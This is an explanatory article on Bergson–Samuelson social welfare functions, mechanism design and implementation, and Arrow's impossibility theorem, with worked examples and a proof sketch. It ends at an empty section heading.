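# Bergson–Samuelson social welfare functions and which welfare orderings a mechanism can implement

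## Preferences, welfare orderings and mechanisms

A Bergson–Samuelson social welfare function ranks the possible states of a society from better to worse, given its members' preferences. Abram Bergson introduced the idea in 1938, and Paul Samuelson elaborated it in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947). The idea belongs to welfare economics, which works out what different ethical criteria imply for public policy. Some policies make everyone better off and are easy to recommend, but most help some people and hurt others. A Bergson–Samuelson function covers both kinds because it ranks every pair of states.

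In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning individual preferences into a social ranking can meet a short list of plausible conditions. Many economists inferred that no satisfactory ranking of this kind exists. Fleurbaey and Mongin, in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated* (2005), argue that this inference is wrong.

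Even if a satisfactory ranking of social states exists, a planner may be unable to reach the best ones when people act in their own interest. To find those states, the planner has to know people's preferences, but only the people themselves know these, and they may benefit from misreporting them. Implementation theory studies whether the planner can reach the best states under these conditions.

### States, orderings and utility

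A social state, or alternative, is a full description of an outcome for society. Suppose a town with three residents, Ann, Ben and Cara, can pay for either a bridge or a library, but not both. The town with the bridge and the town with the library are two social states. Arrow's most precise version of the description lists the goods each person has, the labour each person supplies, the resources used in each line of production, and collective activities, including "the erection of statues to famous men". Most applications need far less detail. In the standard economic model, a state is an allocation, a list of who gets which goods. The letters x, y and z stand for states, and X for the set of all states.

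A preference ordering is one person's ranking of the states, possibly with ties. Write x Ri y for "person i finds x at least as good as y". The relation Ri is an ordering if it has two properties:

- Completeness: for any states x and y, either x Ri y or y Ri x, or both.
- Transitivity: if x Ri y and y Ri z, then x Ri z.

Person i strictly prefers x to y when x Ri y holds and y Ri x does not, and is indifferent when both hold. Transitivity matters for choice because it rules out cycles. Someone who strictly prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has no best option among the three.

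The definition does not restrict the reasons behind an ordering. Arrow imagined a member of the leisure class who ranks states by relative income, and a believer in equality who ranks them by how equal incomes are. Bergson and Samuelson usually assumed that each person cares only about their own consumption and how much they work.

A profile lists one ordering for each person. A resident can order two projects in three ways (bridge first, library first, or a tie), so the town's three residents have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible profiles, or eight if ties are excluded.

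Numbers are often easier to work with than orderings. A utility function Ui represents person i's ordering if Ui(x) ≥ Ui(y) exactly when x Ri y. Only the order of the numbers matters. If Ann prefers the bridge to the library, assigning 1 to the bridge and 0 to the library represents her ordering, and so does assigning 100 and −3. Any strictly increasing transformation of a utility function, such as doubling it or adding ten, represents the same ordering. Comparing Ann's gain from the bridge with Ben's therefore requires an assumption beyond their orderings.

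Every ordering over finitely many states can be represented by a utility function, but some orderings over infinitely many states cannot. The textbook example is a person who ranks bundles of bread and wine by the amount of bread and uses the amount of wine only to break ties. Boadway and Bruce (1984) give the usual remedy of assuming that orderings are continuous. Roughly, this means that a person who strictly prefers x to y still does so after any small enough change in either.

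### The Pareto principle

Most welfare economists want the social ranking to respond to individual orderings at least where those orderings do not conflict. This is the Pareto principle, and it comes in several strengths:

- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, then x ranks above y socially.
- Strict Pareto: if everyone finds x at least as good as y, and at least one person strictly prefers x, then x ranks above y socially.
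- Pareto indifference: if everyone is indifferent between x and y, then x and y tie socially.

Suppose Ann and Ben prefer the bridge. If Cara does too, both weak and strict Pareto rank the bridge higher. If Cara is indifferent, only strict Pareto does. Strict Pareto therefore covers every case that weak Pareto covers and some more. Neither implies Pareto indifference, which covers the case where all three are indifferent.

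Writers do not always mean the same version of the Pareto principle. Arrow's theorem needs only the weak form. Fleurbaey and Mongin point out that Samuelson's version, which he called "individualism", also includes the indifference form. Under that form, two states that give everybody the same utility must tie, however much they differ in other respects, so social welfare can depend on the states only through people's utilities.

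If Cara prefers the library, none of the three conditions ranks the two projects. This is a serious gap for policy. Arrow gives the example of an excise tax on a single commodity. Under the usual assumptions, a government could abolish the tax, redistribute some income, and leave everyone better off. Many different redistributions would achieve this, and they favour different people. The Pareto principle ranks each of them above the original situation, but a government with only that principle to go on could not choose among them. Bergson and Samuelson wanted their function to provide a way to choose.

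### Two meanings of "social welfare function"

Economists use the phrase "social welfare function" for two different objects.

A Bergson–Samuelson social welfare function assigns a number E(x) to each social state x, with higher numbers for better states. As with individual utility, only the order matters; Samuelson wrote that the function "need only be ordinally defined". In the town, one such function gives the bridge 1 and the library 0, and another reverses the numbers. Prasanta Pattanaik, in *Social Welfare Function*, stresses that the choice between them depends on value judgements. The definition itself contains no value judgements, so anyone who wants a specific conclusion about social welfare has to add some openly.

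Arrow's object is a rule that assigns a social ordering to every profile in some range. In the two-project town, one such rule is majority comparison, which ranks the bridge above the library if more residents prefer the bridge, below it if fewer do, and level with it if the numbers are equal. Writing this rule out in full means giving a ranking for each of 27 profiles, 26 of which are not the residents' actual preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow wanted a rule to cover every such profile because a society looks for a procedure before it knows what people's preferences will be.

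Samuelson insisted on the contrast in a 1967 passage that Fleurbaey and Mongin quote. Of 2,197 possible patterns of individual orderings, he said, Bergson needs one: "It could be any one, but it is only one." The figure fits three people and three states, since three states have 13 orderings (six without ties, six with one tied pair, and one with all three tied) and 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197.

The two objects are still closely related. Arrow's rule assigns one social ordering to each profile of individual orderings. If numbers can represent that social ordering, they form a Bergson–Samuelson function for a society with those preferences. Pattanaik also describes how to get from a Bergson–Samuelson function to Arrow's rule. If the function depends only on individual utilities, and its ranking stays the same whenever the utility numbers change but the orderings behind them do not, then each profile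 of orderings has exactly one social ordering, as in Arrow's definition. In 1950 Arrow thought the formal difference "not too important". He saw a larger difference in the inputs, since his individual orderings express people's values, including their views about fairness, while Bergson's express their tastes in their own consumption.

Bergson's and Arrow's functions also differ in purpose. Bergson meant his to express a person's judgement about what is good for society, while Arrow mainly wanted a way to combine opinions into a decision, although he allowed the other reading as well. Pattanaik illustrates the difference with someone who says that a complete smoking ban in public places would be better than a partial one because 99% of the population think so. That may be an adequate reason for society to adopt the ban, but it is an odd basis for the speaker's own judgement about what is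 good for society, because one expects the speaker to have grounds other than a count of opinions.

According to *Abram Bergson*, a National Academies Press memoir of the economist, non-specialists often mistook Arrow's theorem for a proof against the "quite different animal" that Bergson had described. Here, "Bergson–Samuelson function" means a ranking of states for a society with given preferences, and "social ordering rule" means Arrow's rule from preference profiles to orderings. Other work calls Arrow's rule a "constitution" or, in Fleurbaey and Mongin, a "social ordering function". "Welfare ordering" means, more loosely, any social ranking of states, whether it comes from a Bergson–Samuelson function or a social ordering rule.

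### Choice rules, mechanisms and equilibrium

A planner who wants to act on a welfare ordering needs to know which states to aim for. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, express this aim as a social choice rule, which assigns to every profile the set of feasible states that count as socially best. The natural way to get such a rule is to take a social ordering rule and select the feasible states it ranks highest at each profile. Not every social choice rule has this form. For example, one well-known rule selects all the Pareto efficient states, which are usually numerous.

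The town is choosing between a bridge and a library, and its rule selects the project that most residents prefer, leaving ties aside. A planner who knew every resident's preference could order the right project. According to Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, the subject is interesting only because planners usually lack this knowledge. The town's planner knows the two options but not who prefers which.

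The planner therefore sets up a mechanism, which consists of a set of messages for each person and a rule that turns the messages sent into an outcome. In the town, each resident writes "bridge" or "library" on a slip of paper without seeing the other slips, and the planner builds the project that appears on more of them. Dasgupta and colleagues also call a mechanism a "game form". It becomes a game once the players' preferences are specified.

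Suppose Ann prefers the bridge. Her slip matters only if Ben and Cara write different words, and in that case writing "bridge" gets her the bridge. So she never does worse by writing "bridge". Economists call a message a dominant strategy if, whatever messages the others send, the sender likes its outcome at least as much as the outcome of any other message she could send. The same reasoning applies to Ben and Cara, so all three write their true favourites, and the planner builds the majority's choice at each of the eight profiles without knowing which profile is the true one.

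Serrano's (2003) *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules* uses the same set-up, with two candidates and an odd number of voters, as an opening example. Serrano values dominant strategies because they give very robust predictions. Ann does not have to know what Ben and Cara prefer, or guess what they will write.

Many mechanisms give people no dominant strategy, so a planner who uses one of them needs another way to predict behaviour. The usual choice is Nash equilibrium, a list of messages, one from each person, such that nobody can get an outcome they prefer by changing only their own message. Ann now has to predict the other slips correctly, so theorists often assume that the residents know one another's preferences even though the planner does not. Serrano considers this assumption most useful for small groups, such as a home owner and a builder who both saw how the work went.

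Honest slips form a Nash equilibrium in the town, but they are not the only one. Suppose that all three residents prefer the bridge but write "library". If Ann, Ben or Cara alone switches, the library still wins by two slips to one. Nobody gains by switching alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium, even though every resident would prefer the bridge. The case is a little contrived, because each resident is using a message that can never do better than the honest one and sometimes does worse, but it meets the definition. Theorists ask for full implementation because of cases like this. It requires a mechanism's equilibrium outcomes to be exactly the states that the rule selects, at every profile.

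The slips also work because the planner's aim is modest. Suppose instead that the planner cares how strongly residents feel. Each resident can score each project from 0 to 10, and the planner wants the project with the higher total. We make the strong assumption that a point means the same for everyone. The planner asks for the scores and adds them up.

| | Bridge, true score | Library, true score | Bridge, reported score | Library, reported score |
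|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Cara | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 19 | 20 | 10 |

The library wins comfortably on the true scores. But Ann, who slightly prefers the bridge, does best to report 10 for the bridge and 0 for the library whatever the others report, because no other report shifts the totals further in her favor. Ben does the same and Cara does the reverse. All three are playing dominant strategies, and the bridge wins, as it would in a majority vote, even though the planner has a definite welfare ordering that ranks the library first.

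## The Bergson–Samuelson function

Adding up the residents' scores, with each point counting equally, is close to how many economists thought about social welfare before the 1930s. The standard work was Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare*, which John Hicks described in 1939 as the culmination of a tradition that included Dupuit, Walras, Marshall and Edgeworth. In this tradition, utility is an amount of satisfaction. Pigou still used the word that way in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), and took a person's economic welfare to be made up of their utilities. Society's welfare was the total over all its members.

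If an extra dollar brings less satisfaction to someone who already has many, moving a dollar from a rich person to a poor one raises total satisfaction and so counts as an improvement. But people's choices reveal only how each person ranks the options, not whether the poor person's gain in satisfaction is larger than the rich person's loss. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no scientific observation could settle this. Lange (1942), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, called the same problem a "lack of operational significance", because nobody has a procedure for comparing one person's marginal utility with another's.

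Economists who gave up comparing different people's utilities could still use the Pareto principle, but it left most policies unranked. Hicks thought that refusing to advise on policy at all would encourage "the shirking of live issues" and lead to "the euthanasia of our science". Bergson's *A Reformulation of Certain Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1938), published under his birth name, Abram Burk, kept the aim of ranking every social state and based the ranking on openly stated value judgements.

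### From states to utilities

Bergson started with the general function E(x), which may depend on anything in the description of a state. Partway through the paper he narrowed it to functions that respect what he called "Fundamental Value Propositions of Individual Preference". Fleurbaey and Mongin identify these with the Pareto principle, including Pareto indifference. The indifference part is what allows E(x) to be written as W(U1(x), ..., Un(x)), and the argument is short:

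1. Choose a utility function for each person. Take any state x and list the utilities it gives, (U1(x), ..., Un(x)).
2. Suppose another state y gives the same list. Then everyone is indifferent between x and y, so Pareto indifference requires E(x) = E(y).
3. All the states that give this list therefore have the same value of E. Call that value W of the list.
4. Do the same for every list of utilities that some state can give. The result is a function W with E(x) = W(U1(x), ..., Un(x)) for every state x.

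The converse also holds. If E has this form, two states with the same utilities must have the same value, so Pareto indifference holds. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are all indifferent between the bridge and the library, but an observer ranks the library higher because she thinks libraries are good in themselves. An E can represent her ranking, but no W can, because W would have to give two different values for one list of utilities.

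Strict Pareto also requires that W rise whenever one person's utility rises and nobody's falls. Bergson and Samuelson usually assumed self-regarding preferences, which let them write Ui(x) as Ui(xi), where xi is person i's own goods and work.

### Relabelling the utility functions

E is the basic object here, and the utility numbers only represent individual orderings. W is therefore not a formula for trading one person's satisfaction against another's, though it looks like one. Anyone who changes the utility numbers must also change W to keep E the same.

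One welfare function for two people with positive utilities u1 and u2 is W = ln u1 + ln u2, where ln is the natural logarithm. The first person's preferences can also be represented by u1' = u1², because squaring positive numbers preserves their order. Since ln u1 = (1/2) ln u1', the welfare function must then become W' = (1/2) ln u1' + ln u2 to give each state the same value. The table applies both functions to three states.

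| State | u1 | u2 | W | u1' | W' | Old formula, ln u1' + ln u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 6 | 2.48 | 4 | 2.48 | 3.18 |
| y | 4 | 2.5 | 2.30 | 16 | 2.30 | 3.69 |
| z | 3 | 3 | 2.20 | 9 | 2.20 | 3.30 |

W and W' both rank x first, y second and z third. If we relabelled the first person's utility but kept the old formula, y would rank first and x last, although nobody's preferences had changed.

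The general rule works the same way. If ψi is the increasing function that turns Ui into Ui', then W' first undoes each ψi and then applies W:

W'(v1, ..., vn) = W(ψ1⁻¹(v1), ..., ψn⁻¹(vn))

In *Foundations*, Samuelson described the adjustment as changing the form of W to "leave all social decisions invariant". Because E is itself ordinal, any increasing transformation of W' would work equally well, such as 2W' = ln u1' + 2 ln u2.

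The 1/2 in W' offsets the squaring and doesn't mean that the first person counts for half as much as the second. So "equal weights" has no meaning until the utility scales are fixed on other grounds. Pigou's sum depends on such a scale, since its utilities are supposed to measure satisfaction. Bergson rejected this "Cambridge" approach, but according to Fleurbaey and Mongin his only argument in 1938 was that social welfare cannot be a purely factual notion. That argument leaves open whether the sum is the right ethical choice.

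### The conditions for an optimum

Bergson used his function to clarify the conditions for a social optimum that earlier writers had proposed. He derived most of the familiar conditions by maximising a welfare function subject to technical and resource constraints. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* calls his paper the neatest demonstration of what an optimal position for society implies.

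Lange's version of the derivation is easiest to follow with two people, Ann and Ben, and two goods, bread and wine. Write WA for the rate at which W rises with Ann's utility, and MUA(bread) for the rate at which her utility rises with her bread. Define WB and Ben's marginal utilities in the same way. The equation F(total bread, total wine) = 0 describes the largest combinations the economy can produce, and Fbread and Fwine are the rates at which F changes with each total. The planner maximises W subject to this limit. If both people consume some of both goods and the functions are smooth, an optimum satisfies four equations, in which λ is the multiplier on the production limit:

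- WA × MUA(bread) = λ × Fbread
- WA × MUA(wine) = λ × Fwine
- WB × MUB(bread) = λ × Fbread
- WB × MUB(wine) = λ × Fwine

Dividing the first equation by the second removes both WA and λ, and the same step works for Ben. This gives

MUA(bread) / MUA(wine) = MUB(bread) / MUB(wine) = Fbread / Fwine.

The first ratio is the amount of wine Ann would give up for a little more bread, her marginal rate of substitution. The last ratio is the amount of wine the economy has to give up to make that bread, the marginal rate of transformation. Suppose Ann would give up two bottles for a loaf, but making another loaf requires making only one fewer bottle. If the economy made that change and Ann gave up the bottle and got the loaf, she would be better off without affecting Ben, so the original state was not efficient.

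W no longer appears in these conditions. Lange also derived them without W, by maximising one person's utility while holding everyone else's constant. He held that they contain most of the theorems of welfare economics, including every proposition in Pigou's book except those about the distribution of income. Economists could in principle measure both sides of each condition, one by offering people choices between bundles and the other from the technology.

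Dividing the first equation by the third gives a different kind of condition:

WA × MUA(bread) = WB × MUB(bread)

A little more bread must add the same amount to social welfare whether Ann or Ben receives it. This distributional condition cannot be stated without W. The planner has to determine four quantities, Ann's and Ben's bread and wine. Efficiency gives two equations and the production limit gives a third, so the distributional condition is needed as the fourth.

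Relabelling leaves both kinds of condition unchanged. When u1' = u1², the first person's marginal utilities are all multiplied by 2u1, which cancels in the ratio of the marginal utility of bread to that of wine. In the distributional condition, the rate at which W' rises with u1' is the old rate divided by 2u1, so the product of this rate and the new marginal utility is the same as before.

### The utility possibility frontier

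A graph with Ann's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical shows the same division of labour. Plotting the most utility Ann can have at each level of Ben's utility traces the utility possibility frontier. Every point on the frontier is efficient, meaning that one person can gain only if the other loses, so the frontier slopes downwards. At any point inside it, one person could gain without the other losing.

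Suppose Ann and Ben have 100 loaves to share and nothing else. Let each person's utility, uA for Ann and uB for Ben, be the square root of the number of loaves they get. The utility frontier is then the quarter circle uA² + uB² = 100 from (0, 10) to (10, 0).

A social indifference curve of W joins points with the same social welfare, and higher curves lie further from the origin. For W = ln uA + ln uB, uA × uB is constant along each curve. The optimum is where the frontier is tangent to the highest curve it reaches, at about (7.07, 7.07), with 50 loaves each. Boadway and Bruce show that this tangency is the distributional condition again, since an extra unit of income is then worth the same to society whoever receives it. An extra loaf adds about 1/(2a) to W when the person receiving it has a loaves. With 25 loaves for Ann and 75 for Ben, that is 0.02 for Ann and 0.0067 for Ben, so moving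 bread to Ann raises social welfare.

The chosen point depends on W. An observer who prefers ln uA + 3 ln uB would give Ann 25 loaves and Ben 75. Both divisions are efficient, and the frontier gives no reason to prefer either. Even its curvature depends on the numbers used to represent utility, since squaring both utilities turns the quarter circle into a straight line.

The graph also shows that an efficient state can be worse than an inefficient one, contrary to a common misreading of Pareto efficiency. Giving Ann and Ben 40 loaves each and throwing 20 away is inefficient, but it scores 3.69 under the original W, while the efficient division of 99 loaves to Ann and one to Ben scores only 2.30. For any inefficient state, some efficient state is better for everyone, but most efficient states are not.

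### Lump-sum transfers and markets

A planner could in principle reach the optimum by ordering who produces and consumes what. The second theorem of welfare economics gives conditions under which a less intrusive method works: the planner redistributes purchasing power and leaves the rest to the market. If people prefer mixed bundles to extreme ones, production has no economies of scale, nobody's consumption or production directly affects anyone else, and some technical assumptions hold, then every efficient allocation is a competitive equilibrium for some distribution of purchasing power.

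Market prices bring about the efficiency conditions. Ann and Ben face the same prices, so each buys bread until the wine they would give up for a little more bread equals the wine they could buy for the price of that bread. Competitive firms adjust production until the wine given up to make one more unit of bread equals the price of bread divided by the price of wine. All the rates in the efficiency conditions are then equal, even though nobody was trying to equalize them.

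Redistribution must not disturb this, so the theorem relies on lump-sum transfers, which are payments or taxes whose size a person cannot change by behaving differently. An income tax is not lump-sum, because Ann can pay less by working less. It also makes the wage she receives lower than the wage her employer pays, so her willingness to trade leisure for goods no longer matches what her work can produce.

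Suppose the planner has found the best point on the frontier and the prices that go with it. Ann's bundle costs $60, while her work and property bring in $45. Ben's bundle costs $40, and he earns $55. A lump-sum tax of $15 on Ben, paid to Ann, lets each afford their bundle, and at those prices they choose to buy it.

For this calculation, the planner must know Ann's and Ben's preferences to find the frontier and the prices, and what each of them can earn to set the transfer. If Ann learns that she will receive more because she seems unable to earn much, she has a reason to earn less or to understate her abilities. The transfer then depends on her behaviour and is no longer lump-sum. According to the textbook chapter *Optimality and comparability*, the second theorem would resolve the problems of economic policy if governments could apply it, and the obstacle is putting these transfers into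 practice. Boadway and Bruce likewise doubt that either perfectly competitive markets or lump-sum redistribution will exist in practice. A government that can tax only what people actually earn usually cannot reach the optimum described here and has to choose the best outcome it can reach.

### Whose values, and what use is the function?

*Foundations* assigns the choice of W to an "ethical observer", who decides how to rank the levels of satisfaction of different people; neither Bergson nor Samuelson derived W from facts about the economy. Samuelson wrote that "any possible opinion is admissible" for this observer. Respect for individual preferences is one of these opinions, so the Pareto principle is an added condition and not part of the definition of E.

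Lange had in mind valuations made by an agency of the community, such as Congress. In a democracy, these would have to reflect the majority's valuations. The agency could weigh people's utilities, or it could judge the distribution of incomes directly and accept whatever utilities resulted. Lange considered the direct method workable and thought legislators already used it when they designed income taxes.

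Samuelson was less clear about what the observer has to compare. He insisted that ordinal utilities were enough, yet *Foundations* also describes a well-defined W as requiring "interpersonal comparisons of utility". Fleurbaey and Mongin conclude that Bergson and Samuelson used two kinds of comparison at once, one of utility numbers and one of people's economic positions. Only the second kind, which Bergson used in 1938 when he compared individuals' wealth at fixed prices, fits the claim that orderings suffice.

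Fleurbaey and Mongin defend the function against the charge that it cannot exist, but they call it "useless for making policy decisions" because Bergson and Samuelson left its mathematical shape unspecified. The bread example supports this criticism. If we know only that W increases with both utilities, then for every division of the 100 loaves, some admissible W ranks that division first. The condition rules out only wasting bread, which the Pareto principle already rules out.

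The Bergson–Samuelson function shows which conclusions depend on value judgements; it was not meant to supply a policy. Samuelson called it a "legitimate exercise of economic analysis" to work out what follows from different value judgements. Suppose a reform raises output from 100 loaves to 110 but changes the division from 50 each to 100 for Ann and 10 for Ben. Ann could compensate Ben and still be better off than before. In the late 1930s Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor proposed counting such a change as an improvement even if no compensation takes place. If each person's utility equals their number of loaves, the uncompensated reform lowers social welfare from 7.82 to 6.91 under W = ln uA + ln uB, but raises it from 100 to 110 under a function that adds up the loaves. An adviser who recommends the reform without compensation is therefore relying on a view about distribution, even if it is unstated.

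Lange suggested using the analysis in reverse, to check a government's professed values against its policies. Suppose everyone's marginal utility of income is 1 divided by their income. If a government regards incomes of $20,000 and $80,000 as optimal, the distributional condition implies that it gives the richer person's utility four times the weight of the poorer person's. With equal weights, it would have to equalise incomes. Lange allowed money earnings to differ where people accept lower pay for more leisure or pleasanter work. More seriously, the inference depends on an assumption about marginal utilities that nobody can test directly, and on lump-sum transfers. A government that gives everyone equal weight may still accept some inequality if the taxes needed to remove it would reduce output.

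These uses make the reply a convincing account of the function's purpose, but a government setting a tax still needs a particular W. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) tries to obtain one by survey. Respondents state the social value of an extra unit of utility for people at seven levels, from 3 to 9. The study considers functions in which this value falls as utility rises, with a constant elasticity α. The function is Bentham's sum if α is 0, while an α of 1 makes a unit for someone at level 3 count three times as much as a unit for someone at level 9. Whether a government should adopt the public's α is a further value judgement. The numbers must also mean roughly the same for everyone, which the study defends by citing correlations between life satisfaction and objective variables and behaviour. A planner who uses the fitted function therefore cannot relabel each person's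 utility separately.

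## Arrow's conditions and what each contributes to the impossibility

Arrow's theorem is about social ordering rules. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, it says that with at least three states and finitely many people, no such rule meets all five of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every profile of individual orderings.
- Social ordering: the social ranking is complete and transitive at every profile.
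- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, then x ranks above y.
- Independence: if each person ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, then society does too.
- Non-dictatorship: nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the social ranking always follows.

The first four conditions together imply a dictator. In 1950, Arrow derived weak Pareto, the condition that society follows a unanimous preference, instead of assuming it. His premises were independence, that a state never falls in the social ranking because people come to like it more, and that no social preference is fixed in advance.

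With only two states, majority comparison meets all of Arrow's conditions, so there is no impossibility. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority comparison is the only rule for two states that treats people equally, treats the states equally, and responds positively when someone changes sides (Maskin 2024, *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*).

### The proof

A group is decisive if, for every pair of states x and y, society ranks x above y whenever all the group's members strictly prefer x to y, whatever anyone else prefers. Weak Pareto makes the whole society a decisive group. The proof shows that every decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. Some single person must therefore be decisive, which makes that person a dictator.

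The first step shows that if a group wins once against everyone else, it always wins. Suppose that at some profile everyone in group G strictly prefers x to y, everyone else strictly prefers y to x, and x ranks above y in the social ordering.

1. Take a third state z and a profile where G's members rank x first, y second and z third. Let the others put y above both x and z, and rank x against z in any way at all.
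2. Everyone ranks x against y as before, so by independence x ranks above y.
3. Everyone prefers y to z, so by weak Pareto y ranks above z. By transitivity, x ranks above z.
4. The others could have ranked x and z in any way. By independence, then, x ranks above z whenever all of G strictly prefer x to z.

G's power over the pair (x, y) therefore extends to (x, z). To extend it to (z, y), let G's members rank z first, x second and y third, and let the others put x below both z and y. Replacing one state at a time in this way extends G's power to every pair, so G is decisive. Fleurbaey and Mongin note that this step amounts to a form of neutrality, which became central to later disputes.

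The second step splits a decisive group G into one member and the rest, and uses this profile:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member of G | x | y | z |
| The rest of G | z | x | y |
| Everyone outside G | y | z | x |

All of G prefer x to y, so x ranks above y. Since the social ranking is complete, either x ranks above z or z ranks at least as high as x. If x ranks above z, it does so even though only the single member prefers x to z, so by the first step that member is decisive alone. If z ranks at least as high as x, then by transitivity z ranks above y. Only the rest of G prefer z to y, so they are decisive without the single member. Either way a smaller group is decisive, and repeating the argument leaves one decisive person.

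### A complete and transitive ranking

Majority comparison meets every condition except transitivity. Suppose the town can also build a park, and the residents' orderings are as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | bridge | library | park |
| Ben | library | park | bridge |
| Cara | park | bridge | library |

Two out of three residents prefer the bridge to the library, two prefer the library to the park, and two prefer the park to the bridge. The majority ranking is a cycle, so every project loses to another. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. The residents' preferences follow the same pattern as the profile in the second step of the proof. Arrow thought Congress had recently produced a real case when it considered three options for federal aid to education: no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

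Arrow first defended transitivity as part of rational choice. James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow was transferring a property of individual choice to society. Arrow then argued, more practically, that a transitive ranking makes the result independent of the order in which options are compared. If the town votes first between the bridge and the library, and then between the winner and the park, the park wins. If it votes first between the library and the park, and then between the winner and the bridge, the bridge wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the project.

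This second reason supports less than Arrow assumed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, path independence requires only strict social preference to be transitive, not ties. A rule that ranks x above y where strict Pareto requires it, and treats all other pairs as tied, has this property and meets Arrow's other conditions. Suppose Ann ranks the bridge first, the library second and the park third, while Ben and Cara rank the park first, the bridge second and the library third. The park then ties with both other projects, although the bridge ranks above the library.

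Allan Gibbard proved that every rule of this kind creates an oligarchy, a group that gets its way whenever its members agree. Each member can also stop society from strictly preferring a state that he or she likes less. Under the rule just described, the oligarchy is the whole town. Any disagreement produces a tie, so the rule, like the Pareto principle, doesn't help to choose between efficient states.

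### Weak Pareto and non-dictatorship

Arrow thought that one could reject weak Pareto only by adopting a philosophy of "systematically denying people whatever they want". A rule that gives the same ranking at every profile violates weak Pareto and meets the other four conditions, but it ignores people's preferences. Weakening the condition instead of dropping it allows very few other rules. Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton (2004), in *Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments*, discuss a theorem of Robert Wilson's that replaces weak Pareto with the much weaker condition that the rule may not exclude any social preference in advance. Society must then be indifferent between all alternatives, or have a dictator, or have an inverse dictator, whose strict preferences it always reverses.

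The main objection to weak Pareto comes from Amartya Sen, who proved in 1970 that it can conflict with personal liberty. Suppose Ann disapproves of a novel and would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it herself than let Ben read it. Ben would most like Ann to read it, then to read it himself, and he likes it least if nobody does. If Ann's preference settles whether she reads, "nobody reads" ranks above "Ann reads". If Ben's preference settles whether he reads, "Ben reads" ranks above "nobody reads". But both prefer "Ann reads" to "Ben reads", so weak Pareto ranks them in that order, which completes a cycle. This is a reason to limit weak Pareto where rights are at stake, but the objection has less force in choices such as whether to build a bridge or a library.

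A rule that copies Ann's ordering at every profile meets every condition except non-dictatorship, but few people would give that condition up. The word "dictator" can mislead. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a committee member always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. If the committee has three members and decides by majority, this conformist is always on the winning side and so counts as a dictator, despite having no power. The example works only if we exclude profiles in which the conformist disagrees with both colleagues. When the rule covers every profile, a dictator prevails even against everyone else.

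### Independence and Borda's rule

Maskin defends independence, up to a point, as a protection against vote splitting. In his example, which uses three candidates from the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump first, Kasich second and Rubio third, 35% rank Kasich first, Trump second and Rubio third, and 25% rank Rubio first, Kasich second and Trump third. Trump wins under plurality rule, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. If the 25% moved Rubio to the bottom of their ranking, Kasich would win with 60% of the first places. Independence rules out this kind of reversal, because no voter would have changed their ranking of Kasich and Trump relative to each other.

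It also excludes Borda's rule, which meets Arrow's other four conditions. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the rule in 1781. With three states, each voter gives three points to their first choice, two to their second and one to their third, and society ranks the states by total points. Maskin gives an example in which 55% of voters always rank y first, x second and z third. The other 45% always put x first but change the position of z. The table gives the points per 100 voters.

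| Ordering of the 45% | x | y | z | Social ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, z, y | 245 | 210 | 145 | x, y, z |
| x, y, z | 245 | 255 | 100 | y, x, z |

Everyone ranks x against y the same way in both rows, yet moving z reverses the social ranking of x and y. Vote splitting is not the cause, since nobody ranks z first. One can read z's position as information about intensity, because people who put z between x and y may feel more strongly about the difference between them. But if the second row shows the true preferences, the 45% could get x by reporting their ordering from the first row instead. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem describes this problem in general.

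### Arrow's defences of independence

Arrow's best-known defence of independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns an election in which a candidate dies after people have handed in their ranked lists. He thought officials should cross out the dead candidate's name and use only the order of the remaining names, since the result should not depend on whether the death came before or after polling day. He supported this with an example in which a Borda count fails the test. Two voters rank four candidates in the order x, y, z, w, and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. With four points for first place and one for last, x wins with 10 points to z's 8. If y dies and the votes are recounted with three points for first place, x and z tie at 7, although every voter preferred x to y.

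Arrow's example makes recounting look bad, but it doesn't justify independence. Independence concerns two preference profiles over the same states, while in the example one candidate disappears and nobody's preferences change. The officials could keep the original points and elect x, whose 10 points still beat z's 8. The death would then make no difference, but the rule would violate independence because z's points depend on where voters placed y. Arrow's instruction to cross out the dead candidate's name excludes this procedure, but he needs to justify that instruction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bengt Hansson concluded that Arrow had confused two conditions, though others disagree.

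Arrow's second defence is about distribution. Suppose everyone agrees on a fair division of bread and wine, in which wine-lovers get more wine and less bread than abstainers. Then all the wine is destroyed. Arrow felt that wine-lovers should not get more than an equal share of bread, because "desires in conflict with reality are not entitled to consideration". Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that this justifies at most ignoring people's taste for wine when there is none, but not ranking two divisions of bread and wine solely by people's preferences between those two divisions. To judge whether Ann or Ben is worse off, an observer might want to know which other bundles each would accept in exchange for their own.

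Independence forbids comparisons between people that work through other possible states. In 1950 Arrow regarded that as a merit, because he wanted to exclude comparisons between people. By 1967 he found the condition "stricter than desirable", since preferences about unavailable options might make such comparisons possible. Several writers have proposed milder versions. Elisha Pazner's, for example, lets the ranking of x and y depend on which options each person finds exactly as good as x or y.

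### Pearce's observer

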